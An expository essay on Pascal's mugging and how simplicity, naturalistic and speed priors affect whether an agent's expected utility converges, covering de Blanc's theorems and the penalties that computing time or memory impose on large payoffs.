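# Naturalistic priors over universes and the problem of very large payoffs

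## The problem of large payoffs and what a prior is

In decision theory, a prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses before considering its evidence. On the standard view, a rational agent combines these probabilities with the value of the possible outcomes and picks the action that does best on average. This procedure runs into trouble when a hypothesis is easy to state and impossible to rule out, and puts an enormous number of lives at stake. However unlikely the hypothesis is, it can outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Some proposed remedies change the agent's prior rather than its values. One candidate is a naturalistic prior, which assigns probabilities to whole universes and treats the agent as one of the things inside them.

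The best-known example of the problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) replaces the threat with an offer, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The stranger is now a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as a computer simulation, and for five dollars he will save 3↑↑↑↑3 people from death.

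The arrows are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. A single arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A double arrow repeats the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), or 3 to the 27th power, which is 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double one, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. The stranger's number has a fourth arrow and equals 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3). The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write out even 3↑↑↑3 in ordinary digits. Yet a very short computer program could print either number, given enough time and memory.

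The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky's point was that no probability an ordinary listener would give to the stranger telling the truth is small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3. Even if that probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and he left the problem open.

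Some readers of the post objected that the stranger might just as well kill the people after he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel. The objection works for an agent that calculates only if they cancel exactly. Another reader replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, and if this is even slightly true of strangers with magic powers, the remaining difference still gets multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. It may not be true of them, but that is little comfort, because the agent's decision would then depend on its best guess about the honesty of Matrix Lords.

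### Utility, evidence and the likelihood ratio

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin game that costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player gains two dollars on heads and loses one on tails. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility to the player, the expected utility of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2, compared with 0 for staying out, so the player should play. The same rule applies to small probabilities. For an agent that values every life equally, a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people has the same expected utility as saving two people for certain, so it is better than saving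 one person for certain.

The probabilities in such a sum depend on both the prior and the evidence. Suppose a bag holds 999 fair coins and one with heads on both sides, and somebody draws a coin at random. The prior probability that it is the two-headed one is 1 in 1,000. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The two-headed coin would always do this, while a fair coin would do it with probability 1 in 1,024. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false) is therefore 1,024 to 1. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 1,024 to 999, so an observer should now think the coin is about as likely to be two-headed as fair.

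We can count such ratios in bits, one bit for every factor of two, so the ten heads supply 10 bits of evidence. Large amounts of evidence are easier to get than one might expect. *Pascal's Muggle* describes someone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the result. That exact sequence had a prior probability of 1 in 1,048,576, but the person who watched the flips now reasonably believes it occurred.

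### Description length and the simplicity prior

The prior for the bag of coins comes from counting the coins, but nobody has counted the possible universes, so a prior over them has to come from somewhere else. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the usual answer, which is to base the prior on simplicity, measured by the length of a description. They compare a random thousand-digit number with the number that consists of one thousand 9s in a row. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" completely describes the second number, while the random number has no complete description much shorter than the number itself.

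To make this exact, we treat descriptions as computer programs. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference computer, the universal machine. This length depends on the choice of machine. For any string, however intricate, somebody could build a machine with that string wired into it, and the string would count as simple on that machine. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such machines are pathological, and that a short program should translate between any two natural machines. An object's description lengths on two natural machines would then differ by at most the length of the translating program. They concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition.

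A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe a weight of about 2^-K. The standard version is the universal prior, which grew out of work Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe than its rival starts out about a million times less probable, and it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of that size to become equally probable.

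Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the intuition for halving the weight with each extra bit, rather than dividing it by three or ten. The number of possible explanations grows exponentially with their length, so any particular long one should get less weight. Rathmanner and Hutter offer a more physical picture, in which the universal machine runs a program chosen by coin flips, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. A particular 20-bit program has a 2^-20 chance of turning up, and the prior probability of a world is the chance that random input makes the machine produce it.

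Two features of this prior make the mugging possible. It gives every computable hypothesis positive weight, so the Matrix Lord's claim never has zero probability. It also weights programs only by their length, not by their running time or memory use, so a short program that builds an immense universe is as probable as one of the same length that prints a few digits and stops.

### When size outruns complexity

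A prior that falls by a factor of a million for every twenty bits of description length penalizes moderately large payoffs severely enough. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. Since 2^-332 is about 10^-100, a description length of 332 bits, or roughly forty characters of text, reduces the expected number of lives saved to about one. The words "Matrix Lord" are shorter, but they are not a complete description. A program for the stranger's story would have to contain the laws of the higher universe he comes from and a mind that wants to make this offer, so it would surely run well past 332 bits. Yudkowsky draws a parallel with Thor, who sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations but would take a far longer program to simulate. The expected number of lives saved is therefore well below one, and the agent can turn down the offer.

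If the stranger instead offers a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the description would need about 3.3 googols of bits to offset the payoff. That is more than a hundred billion billion bits for every atom in the observable universe. But the program needs only one more exponentiation, which adds a handful of bits. Even on a generous estimate of 10,000 bits for the whole hypothesis, its prior probability is about 10^-3010, and the expected number of lives is 10 to the power of (a googol minus 3,010). Subtracting 3,010 from a googol makes almost no difference. A googolplex is also small compared with the numbers that arrow notation can express, since it falls between 3↑↑4 and 3↑↑5.

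An agent with a simplicity prior faces the problem of large payoffs even if no stranger in an alley makes it an offer. Its hypotheses already include short programs for universes in which some trivial act determines the fate of 3↑↑4 people, and slightly longer ones for universes with 3↑↑5. When the agent sums over all of these hypotheses, the terms can keep growing, so its expected utility need not converge.

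*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on possible fixes, sorts priors by how fast the probability of a promised reward falls as the reward rises. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, a mugger who is refused can succeed by naming a bigger number, which wouldn't help him if the probability fell in proportion or faster. The simplicity prior is vulnerable to this, at least for rewards with short descriptions. To avoid the problem, a prior would have to give a googolplex-sized payoff a probability of around one in a googolplex, and penalizing description length cannot do that.

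### Bostrom's mugger and Pascal's wager

Philosophers mostly know a different version of the problem. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal how probable it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Pascal values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days for the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet.

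Yudkowsky complained that this version loses the point. A complexity penalty of 60 bits is enough to offset a payoff of 10^18, and he was himself willing to put the probability that a random person is a Matrix Lord below 1 in 10^18. Bostrom's Pascal loses because he names his probability first and lets the mugger choose the payoff afterwards. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* cites the philosopher Peter Baumann, who objected to this step because he found it extremely implausible that the probability should be independent of the size of the promise. The objection seems right, and it means the dialogue is not a problem for simplicity priors. But it does not apply to the 2007 case, where the agent may take the size of the promise fully into account and a googolplex still adds only a few bits to the description.

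The name "Pascal's mugging" has since spread to cases that involve no magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) builds a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it. Yudkowsky had already objected in 2013 that people were calling any high-stakes charitable proposal a Pascal's mugging, whether or not its probability was low. He thought that ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, with its 10^80 atoms, should not produce the problem. Even if one disagrees with him about how to act on small chances of large benefits, a prior that halves with every added bit of description can become small enough to offset numbers of that size.

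Pascal's original wager, by contrast, has an infinite payoff. If God exists, a person who wagers for God gains infinite utility, and infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The argument therefore works equally well for every probability that is neither zero nor infinitesimal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Changing the prior can answer it only by making the probability zero or infinitesimal. There are other replies, such as that rival gods may also offer infinite rewards, which would leave no reason to prefer one god over another. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) makes the size of the probability matter again by representing the value of heaven as a particular infinite quantity, kω, so that a chance p of heaven is worth pkω and a smaller chance is worth less. A finite payoff does not require this approach, because however large the payoff is,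 a small enough probability can offset it. This is why it is sensible to look to the prior for a solution to the mugging.

### A prior for an agent inside the world

Solomonoff's prior was designed for an agent that stands apart from its environment and tries to predict the next bit the environment outputs. Soares points out that no real reasoner is in that position, because a real agent is made of parts of the world, and the world computes it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties for such embedded agents, which have to reason about themselves as one more physical system. Solomonoff's prior does not inherently favour worlds that contain the predictor. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that Solomonoff induction does not expect to be "running on a computer", although anything that makes inferences about our universe must be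 part of it.

A naturalistic prior assigns probabilities to whole universes that contain the agent and to the agent's location in each one. A description of the physics alone does not determine what the agent will see, so a hypothesis usually also needs a bridge rule, which picks out the physical events that are the agent's own observations (such as the values of the pixels in its camera). *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which presents a formal theory of agents inside their world, says that bridge rules make hypotheses considerably longer.

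Under an ordinary simplicity prior, the probability of the Matrix Lord story depends only on the length of the program that describes it. But the story also puts the agent in an unusual location, because the agent is the one person out of a googolplex whose five dollars decide what happens to the others. A prior over locations has to assign a probability to that coincidence, and the probability might be small enough to offset the large payoff.

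A prior should express what it is reasonable to believe before seeing the evidence. Decreeing that probabilities shrink as payoffs grow would avoid Pascal's mugging, but a wish to keep five dollars has no bearing on how universes are built or where in them an agent is likely to be. This leaves two questions. What would a naturalistic prior look like, in enough detail that an agent could in principle use it? And would it make vast influence improbable for a reason that someone who had never heard of the mugging would accept?

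## Why a simplicity prior makes expected utility diverge

An agent with a simplicity prior has infinitely many hypotheses, so its expected utility is a sum of infinitely many terms. Such a sum converges if its running total approaches a finite number. For instance, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges to 1, while 1 + 1 + 1 + … diverges because its total eventually passes every finite number. A sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, so expected utility diverges if the utilities rise faster than the probabilities fall. This happens under a simplicity prior with or without a mugger.

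### Short programs for enormous populations

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a set of working notes, describes a family of programs that produces the divergence. The programs differ only in the value of a number m. Each one stores every observation the agent has made so far, along with a routine that simulates one person living a long and happy life. The program plays back the observations, computes f(m) = m↑↑↑m, and then runs the routine that many times.

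Everything in the program apart from m takes a fixed number of bits, C. Writing m in binary takes about log₂ m bits, so the whole program is about C + log₂ m bits long and has a prior weight of about 2^(-C)/m. If each happy life is worth one unit of utility, the program adds about 2^(-C) × f(m)/m to the agent's expected utility.

For m = 1, f(m)/m is 1. For m = 2, f(m) is 4, so the quotient is 2. For m = 3, f(m) is 3↑↑↑3, a power tower of trillions of threes, and dividing it by 3 makes no noticeable difference. The terms keep growing, so the sum diverges.

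C is large because it must cover a lifetime of observations, but it is the same for every program in the family. Suppose C is 10^20 bits, enough to store eighty years of uncompressed high-definition video. The factor 2^-C is then about 1 in 10^(3 × 10^19). A tower of five threes is far larger than 10^(3 × 10^19), so the program with m = 3 outweighs the penalty.

The agent's evidence does not prevent the divergence either. Every program in the family reproduces the past observations exactly, so each gives them probability 1, which no rival hypothesis can exceed. Ordinary physics has a much higher prior weight because it describes the same observations in far fewer bits. But this only makes the family less probable by a constant factor. New observations will rule out some of these programs, and others that also store the new observations will replace them, with a slightly larger C and the same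 f(m).

The notes assume that value rises in proportion to the number of copies of an identical experience, and they separate the "real" part of the simulated universe from a workspace in which the machine computes m↑↑↑m. A reader might reject either assumption, but expected utility still diverges without them if a computer can calculate the utility of any universe it is given. A program can then search through universes until it finds one worth more than n², and create that one. This program needs about log n bits plus a constant, so its weight is proportional to 1/n and it adds at least a constant times n to the expected utility sum. These terms grow without limit as n increases, even without up-arrow numbers such as m↑↑↑m. One difficulty raised in the notes is that examining a universe might involve simulating the suffering in it. To avoid this, the search would need to prove that a universe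 is valuable without running it.

The programs described so far create the same lives whatever the agent does, so perhaps the agent could ignore them and compare its actions on the remaining hypotheses. But with a few more bits, a program can create the lives only if the agent scratches its head in the next minute, or only if it doesn't. Other programs create miserable lives instead of happy ones. For the comparison to work, infinitely many enormous terms would have to cancel exactly. A reader of the post *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* noted that when a sum contains both huge positive and huge negative utilities, reordering the terms can make the total rise or fall without limit.

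### The normalisation objection

Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, which seems to limit the effect of large payoffs on expected utility. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* makes this argument using P(N), the prior probability that giving $1,000 to a stranger will save exactly N beings. If P(N) falls steadily as N rises, it must fall faster than 1/N, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. P(3↑↑↑3) is therefore much smaller than 1/3↑↑↑3, so the expected number of beings saved by accepting an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 beings is negligible.

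The post argues that the stranger's request is weak evidence. If the chance of hearing the request anyway is p, hearing it can multiply P(N) by at most 1/p. That limit may be less than 100 at a gathering of philosophers, and it would be a few billion if only one person in the world had ever thought of the mugging. An agent that still wants to pay after such a small update must have started with too high a P(N), and it should already have been giving money to strangers who hadn't asked.

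The argument is correct if P(N) falls steadily, but the rules of probability do not require this. They require the probabilities to sum to one, and a sparse set of numbers can account for much of that total. For example, suppose the number m↑↑↑m has probability 2^-m for each m from 1 upwards, and every other number has probability zero. The probabilities sum to one, but the expected value of the number is infinite.

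A simplicity prior has spikes of the same kind. Most numbers as large as 3↑↑↑3 have no description much shorter than their binary digits, so they get a weight of roughly one over their size or less, as the objection requires. But 3↑↑↑3 itself has a very short description, so it gets an enormously higher weight. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states Andrei Kolmogorov's theorem that no computable function that grows without limit can stay at or below the description length K everywhere. It follows that, however slowly such a function grows, K drops below it for infinitely many numbers, so there is no end to exceptions like 3↑↑↑3.

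The happy-lives calculation needs a small correction so that the weights can be normalised. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* sets out Kraft's inequality, by which the sum of 2^-length is at most one for programs written so that the machine can tell where each one ends. If specifying m took exactly log m bits for every m, the weights would be proportional to 1/m and their sum would be infinite, so it must take slightly more. The program has to mark where m ends, and about 2 log log m extra bits are enough for this. The weight is then roughly 2^-C/(m(log m)²), which has a finite sum. The terms in the expected utility still grow when m↑↑↑m is divided by (log m)² as well as by m.

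*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* acknowledges that the problem remains if description length determines the prior, but holds that such a prior makes little sense because it does not fall steadily as the numbers grow. The replies to the post debate whether round numbers deserve special treatment. One side points out that people who invent numbers tend to choose round ones, whereas the number of beings that suffer in our universe probably looks arbitrary, and the shortest way to specify it may be to simulate the universe and count. The other side answers that the hypotheses also include a universe with unlimited computation, where somebody builds a computer that uses it and, for fun, enters 3↑↑↑↑3 as the number of people to create and kill. Each step is improbable, but their combined probability is still far greater than 1/3↑↑↑↑3. The first side has a good reason to distrust a stranger who quotes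 a round number, but the second side seems to be right about the sum over all hypotheses, because a small fixed probability that somebody chose the population with a short formula is enough to make the sum diverge.

Expected utility can diverge even if the prior falls steadily as N grows. Suppose P(N) is proportional to 1/N², which has a finite sum. A single offer to save N beings then has an expected value proportional to 1/N, so the mugger can't make the offer more attractive by increasing N. But the expected number of beings over all N is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

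A related objection is that the calculation should use the complexity of the world rather than that of the number of people in it. *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues that a program for a world of n people needs enough memory to keep track of all of them, so the world has a complexity of n even if the number n is simple. But a loop that runs one routine n times is a short program even if n is enormous, and if the lives happen one after another, it can reuse the same memory for each. An agent may choose to count memory as well, but then it is no longer using a simplicity prior.

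### De Blanc's theorem of 2007

The happy-lives family shows that the sum diverges for one kind of utility function. Peter de Blanc had already proved a much more general result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In his model, the environment is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent chooses an input, and its utility depends on the output the environment returns. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and knows their outputs.

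De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that agrees with its data.
- Some computable function puts a positive lower bound on these probabilities. Given the position of a program in a standard list of all programs, it returns a number that the probability of the corresponding hypothesis cannot be below.
- The utility function is unbounded, and a computable function that is itself unbounded provides a lower bound on its absolute value.

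A simplicity prior satisfies the first two, because 2^-length is a computable lower bound on the weight of a program's hypothesis.

The proof uses a function B that outgrows every computable function. For an input k that the agent has not yet tried, B(x) is the largest output that any of the first x programs in the list gives on k, ignoring those that run forever. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which record the most that a halting program of a given size can do. No computer can calculate B in general, because that would require determining which programs halt.

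Suppose some computable function f is at least as large as B from some point onwards. Adding a big enough constant to f gives a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program that ignores its input and outputs F(p), where p is the program's own position in the list. B(p) is the largest output among the programs up to position p, including this one, so B(p) is at least F(p). This contradicts F being larger than B everywhere, so B must exceed every computable function infinitely often.

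De Blanc then builds hypotheses from the programs that set these records. For each j, he takes the program among the first j that outputs B(j) and converts it into an environment. On the inputs the agent has already tried, the environment returns the known results. On any other input, it runs the record-setting program on k to obtain B(j), searches for an output whose utility is at least that large in absolute value, and returns that output. The search always succeeds because the utility function is unbounded in the way he assumed.

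A computer can do this conversion for any program without knowing whether the program halts, so it can also calculate a number q(j) such that every valid environment built from the first j programs has a probability of at least 1/q(j). Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, the environment has a probability of at least 1/q(j) and a utility of absolute value at least B(j), so their product has an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

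A bounded utility function has a convergent expectation because the probabilities add up to one. Every computable utility function is its own computable lower bound, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof applies to any simplicity prior with a computable penalty on description length alone, however severe. Suppose an agent divides the weight by a googolplex for each extra bit instead of halving it. The new weights still have a computable lower bound, and B still exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, so expected utility still diverges.

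### An alleged counterexample

The forum post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, written by someone who found the proof hard to follow, gives an example meant to refute the theorem. The utility of an output is the output itself, so utility is unbounded. In a series of possible worlds, the i-th world never returns more than 2^i and has probability 3/4^i. These probabilities add up to one. The i-th world adds at most 3 × 2^i/4^i = 3/2^i to the expected utility, so the total is never more than 3.

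The arithmetic is right, but the list leaves out most of the hypotheses that de Blanc requires. Readers replied that the set of possible worlds can't be chosen freely, since it must contain every computable function that fits the data. One reader defined a new function that matches the fourth world on the list for every input the agent has tried, but returns something quite different for all the others. Both functions fit the agent's data equally well, so the new one should be in the set too, but it isn't. The author accepted that he was wrong.

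Another reader suggested keeping all the hypotheses but giving the n-th one a probability of 1/2^n divided by its utility, so that each term of the sum would be at most 1/2^n. However, de Blanc's second assumption requires a computable lower bound that returns an answer for every program. The suggested probabilities have no such bound, because the computation that determines the utility may never halt.

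The divergence depends on being able to calculate how probable a hypothesis would be if it turned out to be meaningful, without knowing whether it is. One participant found this requirement strange and thought the theorem was easy to oversell, because he saw the divergence as an artefact of it. The requirement is less strange than he suggests, since any prior that weights programs by their text, as a simplicity prior does, satisfies it automatically. One also cannot first remove the programs that fail to define a proper hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs compute genuine probability distributions, so Solomonoff's mixture has to include programs that at some point stop making predictions.

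The failed example still shows that excluding hypotheses can make expected utility converge. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that this means giving zero probability to possibilities that nothing has ruled out, such as that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. Few people would object to excluding that one, but an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it, whatever it later observes, so each exclusion should have a reason besides making the sum finite.

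### De Blanc's theorem of 2009

In the 2007 model, the agent chooses a single input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes, as real agents do. In each cycle, the agent performs an action and receives a perception, which may depend on all its actions so far. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far. The agent again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound, and its utility function assigns a value to each infinite sequence of perceptions.

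Since nobody can inspect an infinite sequence, de Blanc calls such a utility function computably unbounded from above if a program can read the beginnings of some sequences and compute a minimum utility for each that holds whatever follows, and if these minimums have no upper limit. Suppose, for example, that an agent's utility is the number of gold coins it sees before the first blank screen, or zero if the coins never stop. After nine coins and a blank screen, the utility is certain to be nine, and a longer run of coins followed by a blank screen guarantees a larger value.

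Given such a utility function, a program can find perceptions that guarantee any desired amount of utility. Because the certifying program might run forever on some candidates, the search runs it on more and more candidates for more and more steps until one of them gives a large enough guarantee. The rest of the proof resembles the 2007 proof. De Blanc turns each program that sets a record for B into an environment that first repeats everything the agent has already perceived, then presents a string of perceptions guaranteed to be worth at least B(j), and afterwards repeats some arbitrary perception forever.

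These environments do not depend on the agent's actions, so they give the same utility under every policy. They also predict the agent's past perceptions with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the evidence cannot lower their probabilities. Infinitely many terms of the sum are therefore still at least 1. De Blanc concludes that if utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is either negative infinity or undefined, and if both conditions hold, it is always undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies in any of these cases. For example, the coin-counting agent, whose utility is never negative, has infinite expected utility whether it looks for coins or sits still.

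### Utility that depends on perceptions

De Blanc defines utility over sequences of perceptions, which assumes that the agent cares only about what it perceives. He calls this assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, and compares the agent to a person who cares about the perception of family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. The proof relies on this assumption because the environments it constructs only have to give the agent the right perceptions. Someone who wants other people to be happy would place no value on a very long film of happy people, so the theorem as it stands does not apply to that person.

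A reader in the discussion of the alleged counterexample doubted that the distinction matters. An agent's perceptions are its only evidence about outcomes, so we could assign each sequence of perceptions the average utility of the outcomes it might indicate. This does give a utility function over perceptions, but it may not be computably unbounded. Perhaps no sequence of perceptions would guarantee more than some modest expected number of happy lives, in which case the proof would not apply.

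Still, the problem can arise without the assumption that the theorem needs. The programs in the happy-lives family create people whether or not the agent ever perceives them, and the programs' contributions to expected utility still grow without limit. This calculation has its own assumptions, chiefly that simulated lives have value and that the value keeps adding up, but many people who care about others would accept them. De Blanc thought his argument might extend to some utility functions that depend on more than the agent's perceptions, but he left the question open.

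### Which assumption to give up

De Blanc ends the 2009 paper with four possible changes to the agent. Its utility function could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem would no longer apply, but the sum could still diverge. Its hypotheses could exclude some computable environments. Its utility function could also be uncomputable, or it could be bounded, which de Blanc considers perhaps the simplest approach.

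De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function measures a sequence of perceptions by its description length. This utility is unbounded, but by Kolmogorov's theorem no program can certify ever larger values of it, so the search in the proof fails. De Blanc states that every policy then has finite expected utility. This is easy to confirm for his illustrative prior, which gives the i-th program a weight of about 2^-i, because the description length of that program's output grows only about as fast as log i. It is hard to see why anyone would want such a utility function, though, since it ranks random noise above everything else.

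Later work on general agents has mostly kept utility bounded, sometimes without using the word. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans with a version of Solomonoff's prior and maximises a sum of rewards. They replace the rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and perceptions and prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They allow only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, and by a standard theorem of topology every continuous function on such histories is bounded. The coin-counting function is not continuous, because it assigns zero to an endless run of coins but ever higher utility to histories that match that run for longer.

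De Blanc's list omits the option of keeping every computable environment but giving up the computable lower bound on each one's probability. A leverage penalty does this because it makes a hypothesis less probable in proportion to its payoff, and no program can calculate the payoff in every case.

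## Priors that penalise computing time or sheer size

The programs in the happy-lives family are short but take an enormous time to run, so the most direct fix is to penalise a hypothesis for its computing time as well as its length. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to such a prior, because no program can calculate how long an arbitrary program will run, and therefore how large the penalty might be.

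### The speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the best-known prior of this kind in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and later devoted a paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (2002). He considers the most efficient way of computing everything and postulates that the things it cannot compute within t steps have a total probability inversely proportional to t.

The method works in phases. In phase i, it takes every program of at most i bits and runs a program of length ℓ for 2^(i-ℓ) steps, so each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Schmidhuber weights phase i by 2^-i and each program by the usual 2^-ℓ. The prior probability of an output x, such as the history of a universe, is then

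S_Fast(x) = Σ_i 2^-i × Σ_p 2^-ℓ(p),

where the second sum covers the programs that produce x in phase i.

A program that needs t steps first succeeds in about phase ℓ + log₂ t. Its weight there is 2^-(ℓ + log₂ t) × 2^-ℓ, or 2^-2ℓ/t, and all the later phases together only double this. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, use this reasoning to show that S_Fast(x) equals the sum of 2^-2ℓ/t over all programs for x, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber's prior therefore charges for length twice. They propose a variant that charges for it once:

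S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^-ℓ(p) / t(p,x),

where t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x. Under this variant, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 1,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a weight of 2^-1020, compared with roughly 2^-2020 under S_Fast.

### When the sum converges

Suppose a hypothesis is a program of ℓ bits that halts after t steps, and each step can add at most one unit of value. Under S_Kt the hypothesis has a weight of 2^-ℓ/t and a value of at most t. The running time cancels out, so the hypothesis adds at most 2^-ℓ to expected utility, and by Kraft's inequality these bounds sum to at most one over all programs. In the happy-lives family, simulating m↑↑↑m lives takes at least m↑↑↑m steps. Dividing by the number of steps therefore offsets the value of the lives, and the remaining terms of about 2^-C/(m(log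 m)²) have a finite sum.

This works only if t includes the time needed to compute everything the agent values. Filan and colleagues study sequence prediction, so their t is the time a program takes to print the data so far. A program could print an agent's observations quickly and then simulate 3↑↑↑3 people without printing anything more, and the simulation would not add to t. Schmidhuber's version avoids this problem if x is the complete history of a universe, including the parts that no observer sees.

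Schmidhuber's prior penalises computing time, but an agent that values each step of an endless program equally would still have infinite expected utility under it. To sample from the prior, one tosses a coin until it lands heads and allows the computation 2^i steps if this took i tosses. (The remaining budget also halves each time the program reads another bit.) Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time is infinite, because a budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^-i, so every possible budget adds one step to the expectation.

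The earlier sum converges because a program that halts after t steps must contain instructions for stopping then, and these make it longer. In the sampling procedure, the coin stops the program, so it needs no such instructions. A heavier penalty, such as 1/t², would make the expected running time finite. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) restates his postulate with a probability "at most inversely proportional to t". This wording would permit the heavier penalty but gives no reason to prefer it.

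### Value that is cheap to compute

The cancellation also assumes that value is at most proportional to the number of steps. If an agent cares about the square of the population, t steps might produce t² units of value, and the contribution of a hypothesis can grow with t again. The problem is worse for an agent that wants a large bank balance, because a program can write "3↑↑↑3" in the bank's records almost immediately. A program could also simulate one happy life and add a note that it counts 3↑↑↑3 times. Most people would deny that the note creates any lives, but that is a judgement about value, which changing the prior cannot settle.

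The number of steps also depends on the universal machine. Filan and colleagues assume that their machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, which is enough for their results on prediction but not for convergence. For example, in a machine made of a three-dimensional grid of cells that all update at once, activity can spread from one cell to about t³ others in t steps, so the machine can perform about t⁴ useful updates. If value is proportional to the number of updates, a penalty of 1/t is far too weak. The penalty would have to depend on the total work done rather than the time taken.

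### What our own universe would cost

Any penalty large enough to stop the mugging also applies to the universe we appear to live in. If computing its history takes, for illustration, 10^120 operations, which is about 2^399, then S_Kt penalises it by about 400 bits, the equivalent of fifty characters of text.

That much evidence is easy to get. Suppose a rival hypothesis predicts each new detail of the night sky no better than a coin toss, while ordinary physics predicts it with near certainty. Four hundred yes-or-no observations would then offset the whole penalty. Evidence can also easily offset the penalty on many past discoveries that the universe is larger than people thought. If there are a trillion galaxies like ours, computing all of them instead of one adds only about 40 bits to the penalty.

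Evidence cannot distinguish between programs that predict exactly the same observations, but a rival program's length might count against it. If a program that computes only what observers see needed just 10^40 operations, it would save a factor of 10^80, or about 266 bits. It would have a higher prior only if its additional instructions for recognising observers and showing them a consistent sky fit into roughly 33 characters, which seems unlikely. But a program that leaves out only regions nobody can ever observe may need just a slightly different starting condition, so an agent with this prior would tend to believe that the universe ends not far beyond what it can see.

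Penalising memory counts much more heavily against our own universe. A halting program with M bits of memory can run for at most about 2^M steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A factor of 2^-M would therefore offset any value proportional to running time, whereas a mild penalty such as 1/M would not. But if each of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe needs even one bit of memory, this factor penalises our universe by 10^80 bits.

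The eighty years of high-definition video in the earlier example came to about 10^20 bits, so no lifetime of observations could make up for a penalty of 10^80 bits, or for the 3.3 googols of bits that a time penalty imposes on an offer to save a googolplex of lives. An agent that cannot be persuaded that atoms exist is plainly defective, even if its inability to be persuaded to pay the mugger might seem ideal.

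### Whether costly explanations are less likely

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky called a penalty on time and space "a hack that solves the problem" but asked whether it was true. He asked whether he should conclude that the universe is probably a coarse simulation of his own mind, since that would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics, and that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

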